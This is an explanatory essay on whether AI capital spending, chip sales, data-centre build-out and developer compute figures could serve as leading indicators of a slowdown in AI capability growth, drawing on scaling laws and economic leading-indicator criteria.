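# Can investment data give early warning of a slowdown in AI scaling?

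## How spending on AI becomes capability

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. More computing power has so far tended to produce better models, and the industry has bought a lot of it. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, spent $156.1 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Accountants call such spending capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing power, cost and performance of AI models.

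Capability tests show whether models are still improving, but only after developers have spent the money. Data on spending and computing power are available earlier, so they might show a fall in what each dollar buys before test scores start to improve more slowly. How much warning they could give depends on what happens between buying a chip and publishing a score.

### Capital expenditure and working chips

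Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a new AI data centre typically costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion (about 68%) pays for IT hardware, which includes the AI chips and the machines and networking around them. The other $14 billion (about 32%) pays for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, construction labour and land.

Some capex adds no computing power in the year it is spent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' AI capex for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and noted that part of it goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to maintaining existing systems.

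Capex is a flow, measured per quarter or per year, but developers train models on a stock, the chips in working order on a given day. The two can move quite differently. If a company buys 100,000 identical chips every year and retires each one after five years, its purchases are flat but its stock grows for five years, to 500,000. If it then cuts purchases by 20%, to 80,000, the stock falls only 4% in the following year, to 480,000. A change in purchases therefore shows up sooner, and as a larger percentage, in capex than in the stock of chips.

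How fast the stock wears out is partly a guess. Epoch AI writes off servers much faster than buildings in its cost model of a one-gigawatt site, and estimates that the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Analysts usually count the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had around 20 million. The choice of unit affects how much growth is measured. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts rose nearly tenfold, from about 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. In H100-equivalents, it rose about 17-fold according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), because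 newer chips do more work per watt.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

The company that pays for a data centre is often not the one that trains a model in it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A cloud company buys chips this year and rents them to developers in later years, so adding its capex to their rent counts the same chips twice. Each specialised developer also uses only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the largest user among them, used roughly 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

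A developer then splits its share of compute between inference, which answers customers' requests, experiments, which test ideas, usually at small scale, and training runs, which produce the models. Experiments and training runs together make up research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that 9.6% of the $5 billion went into the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released. That is about 7% of OpenAI's combined spending on research compute and inference. The rest of the research spending went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

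Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing their shares. Final runs took 12.3% of the research budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends on a rough guess at the size of one video model, and it drops to about 12% without that model family. Three companies is a small sample, but they differ a lot in size and business, and final runs took less than a quarter of the research budget at each.

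The split of compute spending between serving customers and research varies. OpenAI's was roughly even in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The split affects any comparison of spending with capability. If a developer's bill doubles because it has twice as many customers, the extra spending does not directly improve the next model, so capability per dollar appears to fall even though research is no less productive.

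### From chips to a trained model

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the length of the training run, times the fraction of peak speed the chips actually achieve.

Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because its details are public. According to Epoch AI, it was trained on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision Meta used, so at full speed the cluster would have done about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It actually did 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 40% of that. The other 60% is the first big loss in the chain, and it occurs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Experiments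 tend to lose more, because researchers stop, debug and restart them. Power is also lost to overhead. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but up to 1,700 watts by Epoch's count when the chip's share of supporting hardware, cooling and power distribution is included.

The same run also shows how analysts convert FLOP into dollars. Running 16,000 chips for 72 days takes 27.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per hour, which Epoch AI takes as the typical rental price, that comes to about $55 million. If the chips had reached 80% of their top speed, the same model would have cost half as much, so someone with only spending data could mistake a change in utilisation for a change in returns.

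When a developer publishes nothing about its chips, analysts can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), a rule that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) takes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). For Llama's 405 billion parameters and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the rule implies about 16 trillion tokens.

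There is a delay at every step between committing money and having a model that used it, and the total delay is called the lead time. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 probably lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI did not release the model until early 2025. To allow for the gap between training and release, Denain and Wu compare a year's spending with the models released one quarter later.

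Spending and training compute do not have to rise together. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while data centre construction continued.

### Scaling laws

During training a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so on text that it has not seen. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links the loss to the compute, size or data of the run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss followed precise power laws in all three. With a floor added, the basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out, is

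$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is training compute and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. *A* sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

In an invented example, the floor is 1.70, the loss at some starting compute is 2.20, and *α* is 0.1. The removable part of the loss is then 0.50. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.79, which leaves 0.40 and a loss of 2.10. Another tenfold step leaves 0.32 and a loss of 2.02. Each step removes about 21% of what was left, but the first lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second by only 0.08, despite using ten times as much compute. Halving the removable part would take 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times the compute. The gain per extra dollar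 shrinks even when the law holds perfectly, so a shrinking gain is no evidence that anything has changed.

Charts of scaling laws nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. One reason is simply range. On an ordinary axis long enough for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, every run below 10<sup>23</sup> would sit in the first hundredth of the width. The better reason is that a power law turns into a straight line. Subtract the floor, take logarithms, and

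$$\log(L - L_{\infty}) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

which is a line with slope −*α*. A departure from a straight line is much easier to see than a departure from one curve to another.

If the analyst plots the whole loss without subtracting the floor, the line flattens as the loss nears the floor, even though the law has not changed. In the example, the whole loss falls by 4.7% in the first step and 3.9% in the second. The slope is also only an empirical fit over the range of the data, so it may not hold outside that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

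### Better methods, and the score

The loss also falls with algorithmic progress, which means improvements in method that reach the same result with less compute. If a new method needs a third as much compute, a run of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP does as well as a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the old method. The larger number is the run's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A developer that adopts the new method and quadruples its training compute raises its effective compute twelvefold.

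Researchers can measure the efficiency gain from a new method by fitting a scaling law to each method and comparing the lines. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this to compare alternative language models with the standard kind, which writes one token after another. If the lines are parallel, one method needs the same multiple of the other's compute at every scale. If the slopes differ, that multiple changes with the size of the run, and a claim that one method is "three times as efficient" is true at only one scale. Effective compute is therefore less well defined than training compute, which researchers can count.

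The last link is between loss and published scores. Developers advertise their models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, rather than their loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model, and the frontier is the best score any released model has reached by a given date. A scaling law for loss does not by itself predict any of these scores. A small drop in loss may raise the score on one benchmark a lot and leave another unchanged.

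### Leading indicators

Economists have looked systematically for early signs of recessions since the 1930s, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled the first modern list of them. They call a statistic a leading indicator if it turns before the economy as a whole, a coincident indicator if it turns at the same time, and a lagging indicator if it turns afterwards. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, the guide to the main American indexes, classifies average weekly hours as leading, employment as coincident, and the average duration of unemployment as lagging. The order makes sense because employers can shorten shifts before they dismiss anyone, and people who lose their jobs need time to find new ones.

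A leading indicator is used to predict changes in another measure. For the American economy, that measure is the coincident index, according to The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022). For AI, the natural choice is the frontier score, and spending and computing power are candidate leading indicators.

The Conference Board and Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, each give six criteria for judging a candidate. They overlap heavily, and for present purposes they come down to these:

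- There must be a causal reason for the lead. Without one, a good record may be luck.
- The lead must be reasonably consistent. Even the established American leading index ran ahead of downturns by anything from eight to 20 months, so it was better at saying that trouble was coming than when.
- False alarms must be few. An old rule of thumb read three monthly falls in the index as a sign of recession. Of the 13 such runs that the Conference Board lists for 1959 to 2000, four had no recession near them. Waiting for a fourth monthly fall removed two of the false alarms, but the stricter rule then caught only three of the six recessions.
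- The data must arrive promptly, and without so much noise that a real turn takes months to recognise. Averaging over several months cures noise at the price of delay. The Conference Board held that no quarterly series was prompt enough. Companies report capex quarterly, though that may be tolerable if the lead over AI capability is a year or more.
- Later revisions must be small. Zarnowitz reports that the American leading index scored zero out of 100 on this test for 1947 to 1980, mainly because some of its components missed the first release each month. AI figures are exposed to the same trouble: the estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024 rests on documents that investors saw that September, with the final quarter still a projection.

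## What would count as a slowdown, and why efficiency might fall first

Whether spending data can warn of a slowdown depends on what counts as one. People who say that AI has reached diminishing returns can mean any of four things:

- Each extra dollar buys less capability than the last.
- Each tenfold increase in spending buys less than the previous tenfold increase.
- Results fall short of what a fitted scaling law predicts.
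- Capability grows more slowly per year.

Slower growth per year is the event an early warning would have to predict. The other three are possible warnings, some much better than others.

### Four meanings of diminishing returns

Suppose that a developer's score on some capability scale rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in spending.

| Spending ($ million) | Score | Points gained | Points per added $ million |
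|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 0.022 |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, but the gain per added dollar falls tenfold each time. As long as spending rises tenfold every two years, the score grows by 10 points a year. The gain per dollar can therefore fall indefinitely without yearly progress slowing. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that scaling laws for loss have the same property. So a decline in capability per dollar is no warning of a slowdown, because it would have appeared in the best years too.

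A fall in the gain from each tenfold increase in training compute is more informative, but the choice of test alone can cause such a fall. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, estimates this gain on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A tenfold increase adds roughly 12 percentage points at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three at 10<sup>26</sup>, and less than one beyond 10<sup>27</sup>. However, these estimates come from an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%, which Shukla positioned using two models. Any curve of that shape shows shrinking gains as it nears its ceiling, regardless of what the models can do outside the exam.

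El Louadi's (2025) analysis in *Humanity in the Age of AI* has the same problem and a second one. He compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on MMLU, the older version of the exam. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, and he concludes that returns are diminishing. But scores on an exam marked out of 100 cannot keep rising by 16 points a year for long. He also, in effect, divides each year's gain by that year's spending, which would make even the steady developer in the table seem to be in decline.

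On a different scale the same results can look like acceleration. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider tasks made of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, the number of steps *H* that it completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 98% accuracy per step, that comes to 34 steps. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138. The second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, but each doubles the length of the task. The formula is only an illustration, because real models do not have constant accuracy. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, the models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. One model with near-perfect accuracy on the first step fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. Still, the example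 shows that "less per tenfold increase" means little until the analyst has chosen a scale, and the analyst has to choose it before looking at the results.

Measuring shortfalls against a fitted law avoids part of this difficulty, because the law already includes the expected decline. In the earlier loss example, the law predicts a loss of 2.02 after the second tenfold increase in compute. A loss of 2.06 would be a shortfall, which would mean something had changed.

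### The scaling paradox

The charts that persuaded developers to build ever larger models show straight lines. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these lines are evidence of severe diminishing returns, because the charts use logarithmic axes. OpenAI's chart for its model o1, for example, plots accuracy on competition mathematics against compute, with only compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line there means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor. Computer scientists normally regard a method as brute force if the resources it needs grow exponentially with its results. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, he argues, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and would think badly of a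 method that kept needing such increases.

Charts of loss use logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes the decline even harder to see. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* put the exponent for compute at about 0.050, in a formula with no floor for the loss. At that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and concludes that the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. The curve in Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) bends away from a straight line, which Ord interprets as even worse scaling. That part of his case is weaker, since a floor in the loss would also bend the line.

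Ord does not think algorithmic progress changes this assessment. He uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year while better methods have cut the compute needed to a third each year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. But better methods reduce the compute needed for every point on the curve by the same factor, so the curve stays as steep as before. Progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar, and he concludes that the scaling laws are "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

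Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had argued two months earlier that diminishing returns were not news. He was commenting on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, a November 2024 post in which the economist Scott Sumner argued that training on more data must bring smaller and smaller gains. Branwen agreed, but replied that returns had diminished from the start. Developers had measured how fast, and they used the resulting power laws to design their models. A result worse than those laws predict would be news, and in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* Branwen proposes that this is what "diminishing returns" should mean.

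Press reports at the time claimed that several new models had disappointed their developers. Branwen listed quite different things that could have happened:

- The training run might have failed outright.
- It might have run normally while the model learned less than expected.
- Data centres might have been too small for the hundredfold jump in compute that had separated earlier generations. If the new model had only ten times GPT-4's compute, he wrote, a subtle improvement was no surprise.
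- The model might have predicted text as well as planned without doing better on harder tests.
- It might have done better on the tests without users finding it more useful.

Only a model that learned less than expected from a normal run would break the scaling law for loss.

Ord and Branwen hardly disagree about the curve, but they differ over what to compare it with. Branwen's comparison is the better test of whether returns have changed, though outsiders can seldom use it because developers rarely publish the loss or training compute of their best models. Ord's comparison shows how fast spending must grow to keep progress steady, and so how soon it might become unaffordable.

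### Slower inputs or weaker returns

Capability can also grow more slowly for two reasons. In a slowdown of returns, each proportional increase in inputs raises capability by less than before. In a slowdown of inputs, each proportional increase raises capability by as much as before, but inputs grow more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give an equation that separates them. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, devised this measure. In simplified notation, the equation is

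$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where *g*<sub>Y</sub> is the growth rate of the time horizon, *g*<sub>C</sub> that of training compute and *g*<sub>A</sub> that of algorithmic progress. The factor *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. If *ε* falls, returns have weakened. If *g*<sub>C</sub> falls, an input has slowed. A fall in *g*<sub>A</sub> could be either, since researchers might have less compute for experiments or might learn less from the same amount.

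Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Under this assumption, halving the growth of all research compute halves the growth of the time horizon, even if *ε* stays constant. They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 on the old trend. The assumption matters a good deal because it rules out AI systems speeding up research by adding labour.

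Their evidence that *ε* is constant is only suggestive. If *ε* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models built with the same methods. They checked two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found lines that were roughly straight but levelled off at the top. Part of the levelling may be because Meta trained its Llama models on the same text regardless of size, which uses compute inefficiently. After they adjusted for this, a single slope fit better, and R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) rose from 0.906 to 0.949. They still report some evidence of a bend, and two families are too few to show whether it is real.

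Forecasts that growth in inputs will slow do not depend on a bend in the scaling curve. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases its forecast on how long it takes to obtain compute. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. At the largest scale, building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

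The distinction matters for early warning because the two kinds of slowdown can move efficiency in opposite directions. The developer in the table spends $100 million now and is due to spend $1 billion in two years. If spending reaches only $316 million, the score rises by 10 points instead of 20, so capability grows half as fast. But those 10 points cost an extra $216 million, which is a gain of 0.046 points per added million, compared with 0.022 if spending had risen as planned. Anyone who tracked only that ratio would miss a slowdown in inputs, and would also need to track the growth of spending and compute.

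Poor financial returns can also cause a slowdown of inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, steady progress requires ever larger investments, with the largest training runs already costing about $500 million in compute and the next generation projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If these investments don't produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply. The fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow, and progress would depend more on algorithms. This could happen even if every model matched its scaling law exactly, because matching the law doesn't guarantee that customers will pay.

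### The case for an early signal

Efficiency might fall before capability does because developers can make up for weaker returns by spending more. Suppose the tenfold steps in spending in the table bring 20 points, then 15, then about 11. To keep gaining 10 points a year, a developer has to complete the steps in 24 months, then 18, then about 13.5, so its spending has to grow 3.2-fold a year, then 4.6-fold, then 7.7-fold. A chart of the score against spending would show the decline from the second step, while a chart of the score over time would still show steady gains. Those gains slow only when the developer eventually cannot raise its spending any faster.

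For real AI development to follow this pattern, five things have to be true:

1. Compute drives capability.
2. Spending measures compute.
3. Returns decline gradually.
4. Developers mask the decline for a time by spending more.
5. The masking ends.

There is good evidence that compute lowers loss, but its link with useful capability is easier to dispute. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's account of a paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B beating Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beating BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker argues more broadly that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and predict performance on actual tasks much less well. Model size is only one part of training compute, though, so the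 small-model examples are weaker evidence against the link than they seem. Branwen noted in his comments at Econlib that small models improved so much because developers trained them on far more data, which also takes compute. But if better methods account for much of the improvement, progress in capability can speed up or slow down for reasons that spending figures don't capture.

Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, even when it is recorded accurately. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes logical compute, the calculation a model requires, from the physical resources needed to carry it out. The energy used is logical compute divided by an efficiency term, which covers chips, number formats, model design and software, and keeps changing. By Lu's formula, a constant energy budget multiplies cumulative compute by 11 over ten years if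 efficiency stays the same, and by about 90 if efficiency doubles every two years. Capability per dollar could therefore fall because chips had stopped getting more efficient, even if each FLOP still contributed as much to a model's capability. To distinguish this from a fall in capability per FLOP, an analyst needs estimates of compute as well as spending.

The most serious problem with the idea that returns decline gradually is that a new method can reset the curve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in December 2024 about reports that scaling had hit a wall, in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He wrote that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks, but developers had found another way to use compute, by using more of it while a trained model worked on a problem. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, an essay on Ord's later work,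 argues more generally that any long trend consists of overlapping S-curves, and that the industry has twice found a new one as an old one flattened. In the running example, a new method might bring the gain per tenfold increase back from 11 points to 20. A warning based on the earlier fall from 20 to 11 would then have been false, even though the fall was real.

But a reset may be less complete than it looks. The essay points out that developers pay for training once and benefit in every later answer, while they pay for extra inference compute with each answer. If moving up the new curve costs more, benchmark scores can recover more fully than capability per dollar. Returns could also collapse too suddenly for anyone to act on a decline, and the fitted laws cannot rule this out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found no departure from the trend among its largest models and noted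 only that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Even if returns do decline gradually, it is easy to mistake ordinary spending growth for masking. Under an unbroken scaling law, steady progress already requires exponential growth in spending, so rising spending alongside steady gains is normal. Masking requires the growth rate of spending to rise while capability grows no faster. Even this can have other explanations, such as a developer buying chips to serve new customers. Developers might also respond to weaker returns by spending less. Epoch AI expects investors to raise funding in roughly tenfold steps and check the results after each one, in which case spending and capability could slow at about the same time. Some masking would not show up in spending data, because developers can move chips from other uses to training. Epoch estimated that this could keep training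 compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even as developers' total stock of compute grew more slowly.

Ord's argument best supports the claim that the masking will end, because costs that keep multiplying must eventually meet some limit. In his forum comments, collected as *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, he gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. He estimates that developers could increase the compute for this stage about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, that tenfold increase raises the combined total from 1.1 to 2 times pre-training compute, or by about 80%. Another tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much.

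Yet a limit on spending could arrive too late to matter, or matter less than expected. Ord's essay for Forethought acknowledges that revenue may grow much faster than benchmark scores, so that revenue from each generation of models pays for the next, and that AI systems may learn to improve their own methods before the money runs out. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that progress would continue even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, because algorithmic gains of about threefold a year and hardware gains of 1.4-fold would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. That estimate is probably too high, because the threefold figure comes from years when compute for experiments was growing fast, and in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows when that growth slows.

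## What is known about spending and computing power

An analyst needs figures for both money and computing power to tell whether a slowdown comes from weaker returns or from slower growth in inputs. There are six measures, ranging from the capital expenditure of the big cloud companies, which is published promptly but only loosely tied to research, to developers' spending on research compute, which would be the most useful but which analysts can seldom get.

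### Capital expenditure

Listed companies publish their capex every quarter, about four weeks after the quarter ends. Most totals cover Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. By the Financial Times' count, these four spent about $410 billion in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion for the full year.

Third-quarter results hardly changed the companies' spending plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the quarter's spending at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, and the companies' guidance for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Anyone using planned spending as an indicator would have been wrong to interpret Microsoft's cut as a loss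 of confidence.

The totals also depend on what analysts count. Fitzgerald's figure for the first nine months of 2026 is more than $515 billion. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives $496.7 billion, up 93% from a year earlier. Leased equipment probably explains part of the gap, because some companies include it in the capex they announce before paying cash for it.

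A difference of 4% could hide a turning point. If Fitzgerald's nine-month total is right, the guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, between 2% less and 7% more than in the third. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites Financial Times figures of $207 billion for the third quarter and $232 billion still to come in the fourth, a rise of 12%.

The figures also depend on which companies are counted. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* adds Oracle to the big four when comparing hyperscalers' capex with their cash flow. Both groups exclude SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI and has budgeted $88.1 billion for 2026, according to Finance.ua. That is about an eighth of what the big four plan to spend.

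### Chip sales

Chip sales measure computing power rather than money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei deliver each quarter, using financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

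Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowing could also be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

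One supplier can move the series a lot in a single quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed the most, and least certain for Amazon. Growth rates may be more accurate than levels, since an error that stays the same from quarter to quarter cancels out. Epoch's treatment of dates is a bigger problem for early warning. Chip companies' financial quarters often don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch converts them by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each reporting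 period. This spreads any sudden change over neighbouring quarters and makes a turning point harder to spot.

Chips also take time to install after delivery. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The delay changes over time. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

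Top speed is also only a rough guide to what a chip can do for customers, because inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. On an index Epoch AI built to account for these factors, capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to its *Data Insights*. Computing capacity measured by speed alone grew 2.6-fold.

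### Data centres

Satellite images and building permits reveal data centres before they start operating. An analyst can count a site's cooling units to estimate the most power its chips can draw, because the units must remove the heat the chips produce. Epoch's Frontier Data Centers Hub tracks large sites this way as new images and permits become available, without waiting for companies to report.

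The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The record affects how large the largest possible training run can be, but it is a poor guide to the world's total computing capacity, because a company can break it just by putting more of its chips in one place.

The main weakness of these data is incomplete coverage. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports that Epoch's databases of data centres and chip clusters include only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. The databases show capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is compatible with the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, because the longer period includes the surge of 2023. But with so many sites missing, measured capacity can also grow when researchers find a data centre that already existed.

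### What developers have and what they train

Few developers publish how much computing power they use. In September 2026 Epoch AI released estimates for five of them, based on disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own work on data centres. The estimates cover research and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
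|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Among these developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else. If a developer's compute tripled in a year when it was expected to quadruple, the developer would have 25% less than expected. A shortfall of that size would fall inside the interval for every developer in the table except SpaceXAI. The estimates also came out more than eight months after the date they describe.

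Epoch AI also estimates training compute for individual models in a public database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. It acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models since early 2025, and no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026 are reliable enough to extend the trend.

Even a complete record of compute for final training runs would leave out most research compute. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments and other research took about 66% of compute spending, and final training runs took 7%. Compute for final runs could stop growing while compute for experiments grew, or the other way round.

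Listing documents from the smaller Chinese developers report research and inference spending separately. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. These figures come from company accounts rather than estimates, but neither company builds the most advanced models.

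### Anthropic's share prospectus

The best evidence on a leading developer is Anthropic's share prospectus, which the company published in full on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the American market regulator. OpenAI has also filed confidentially but has not published a prospectus, and it has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Outsiders know OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 only through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes those reports, which put OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft.

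Anthropic disclosed its total bill for compute and infrastructure and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to its models (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
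| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

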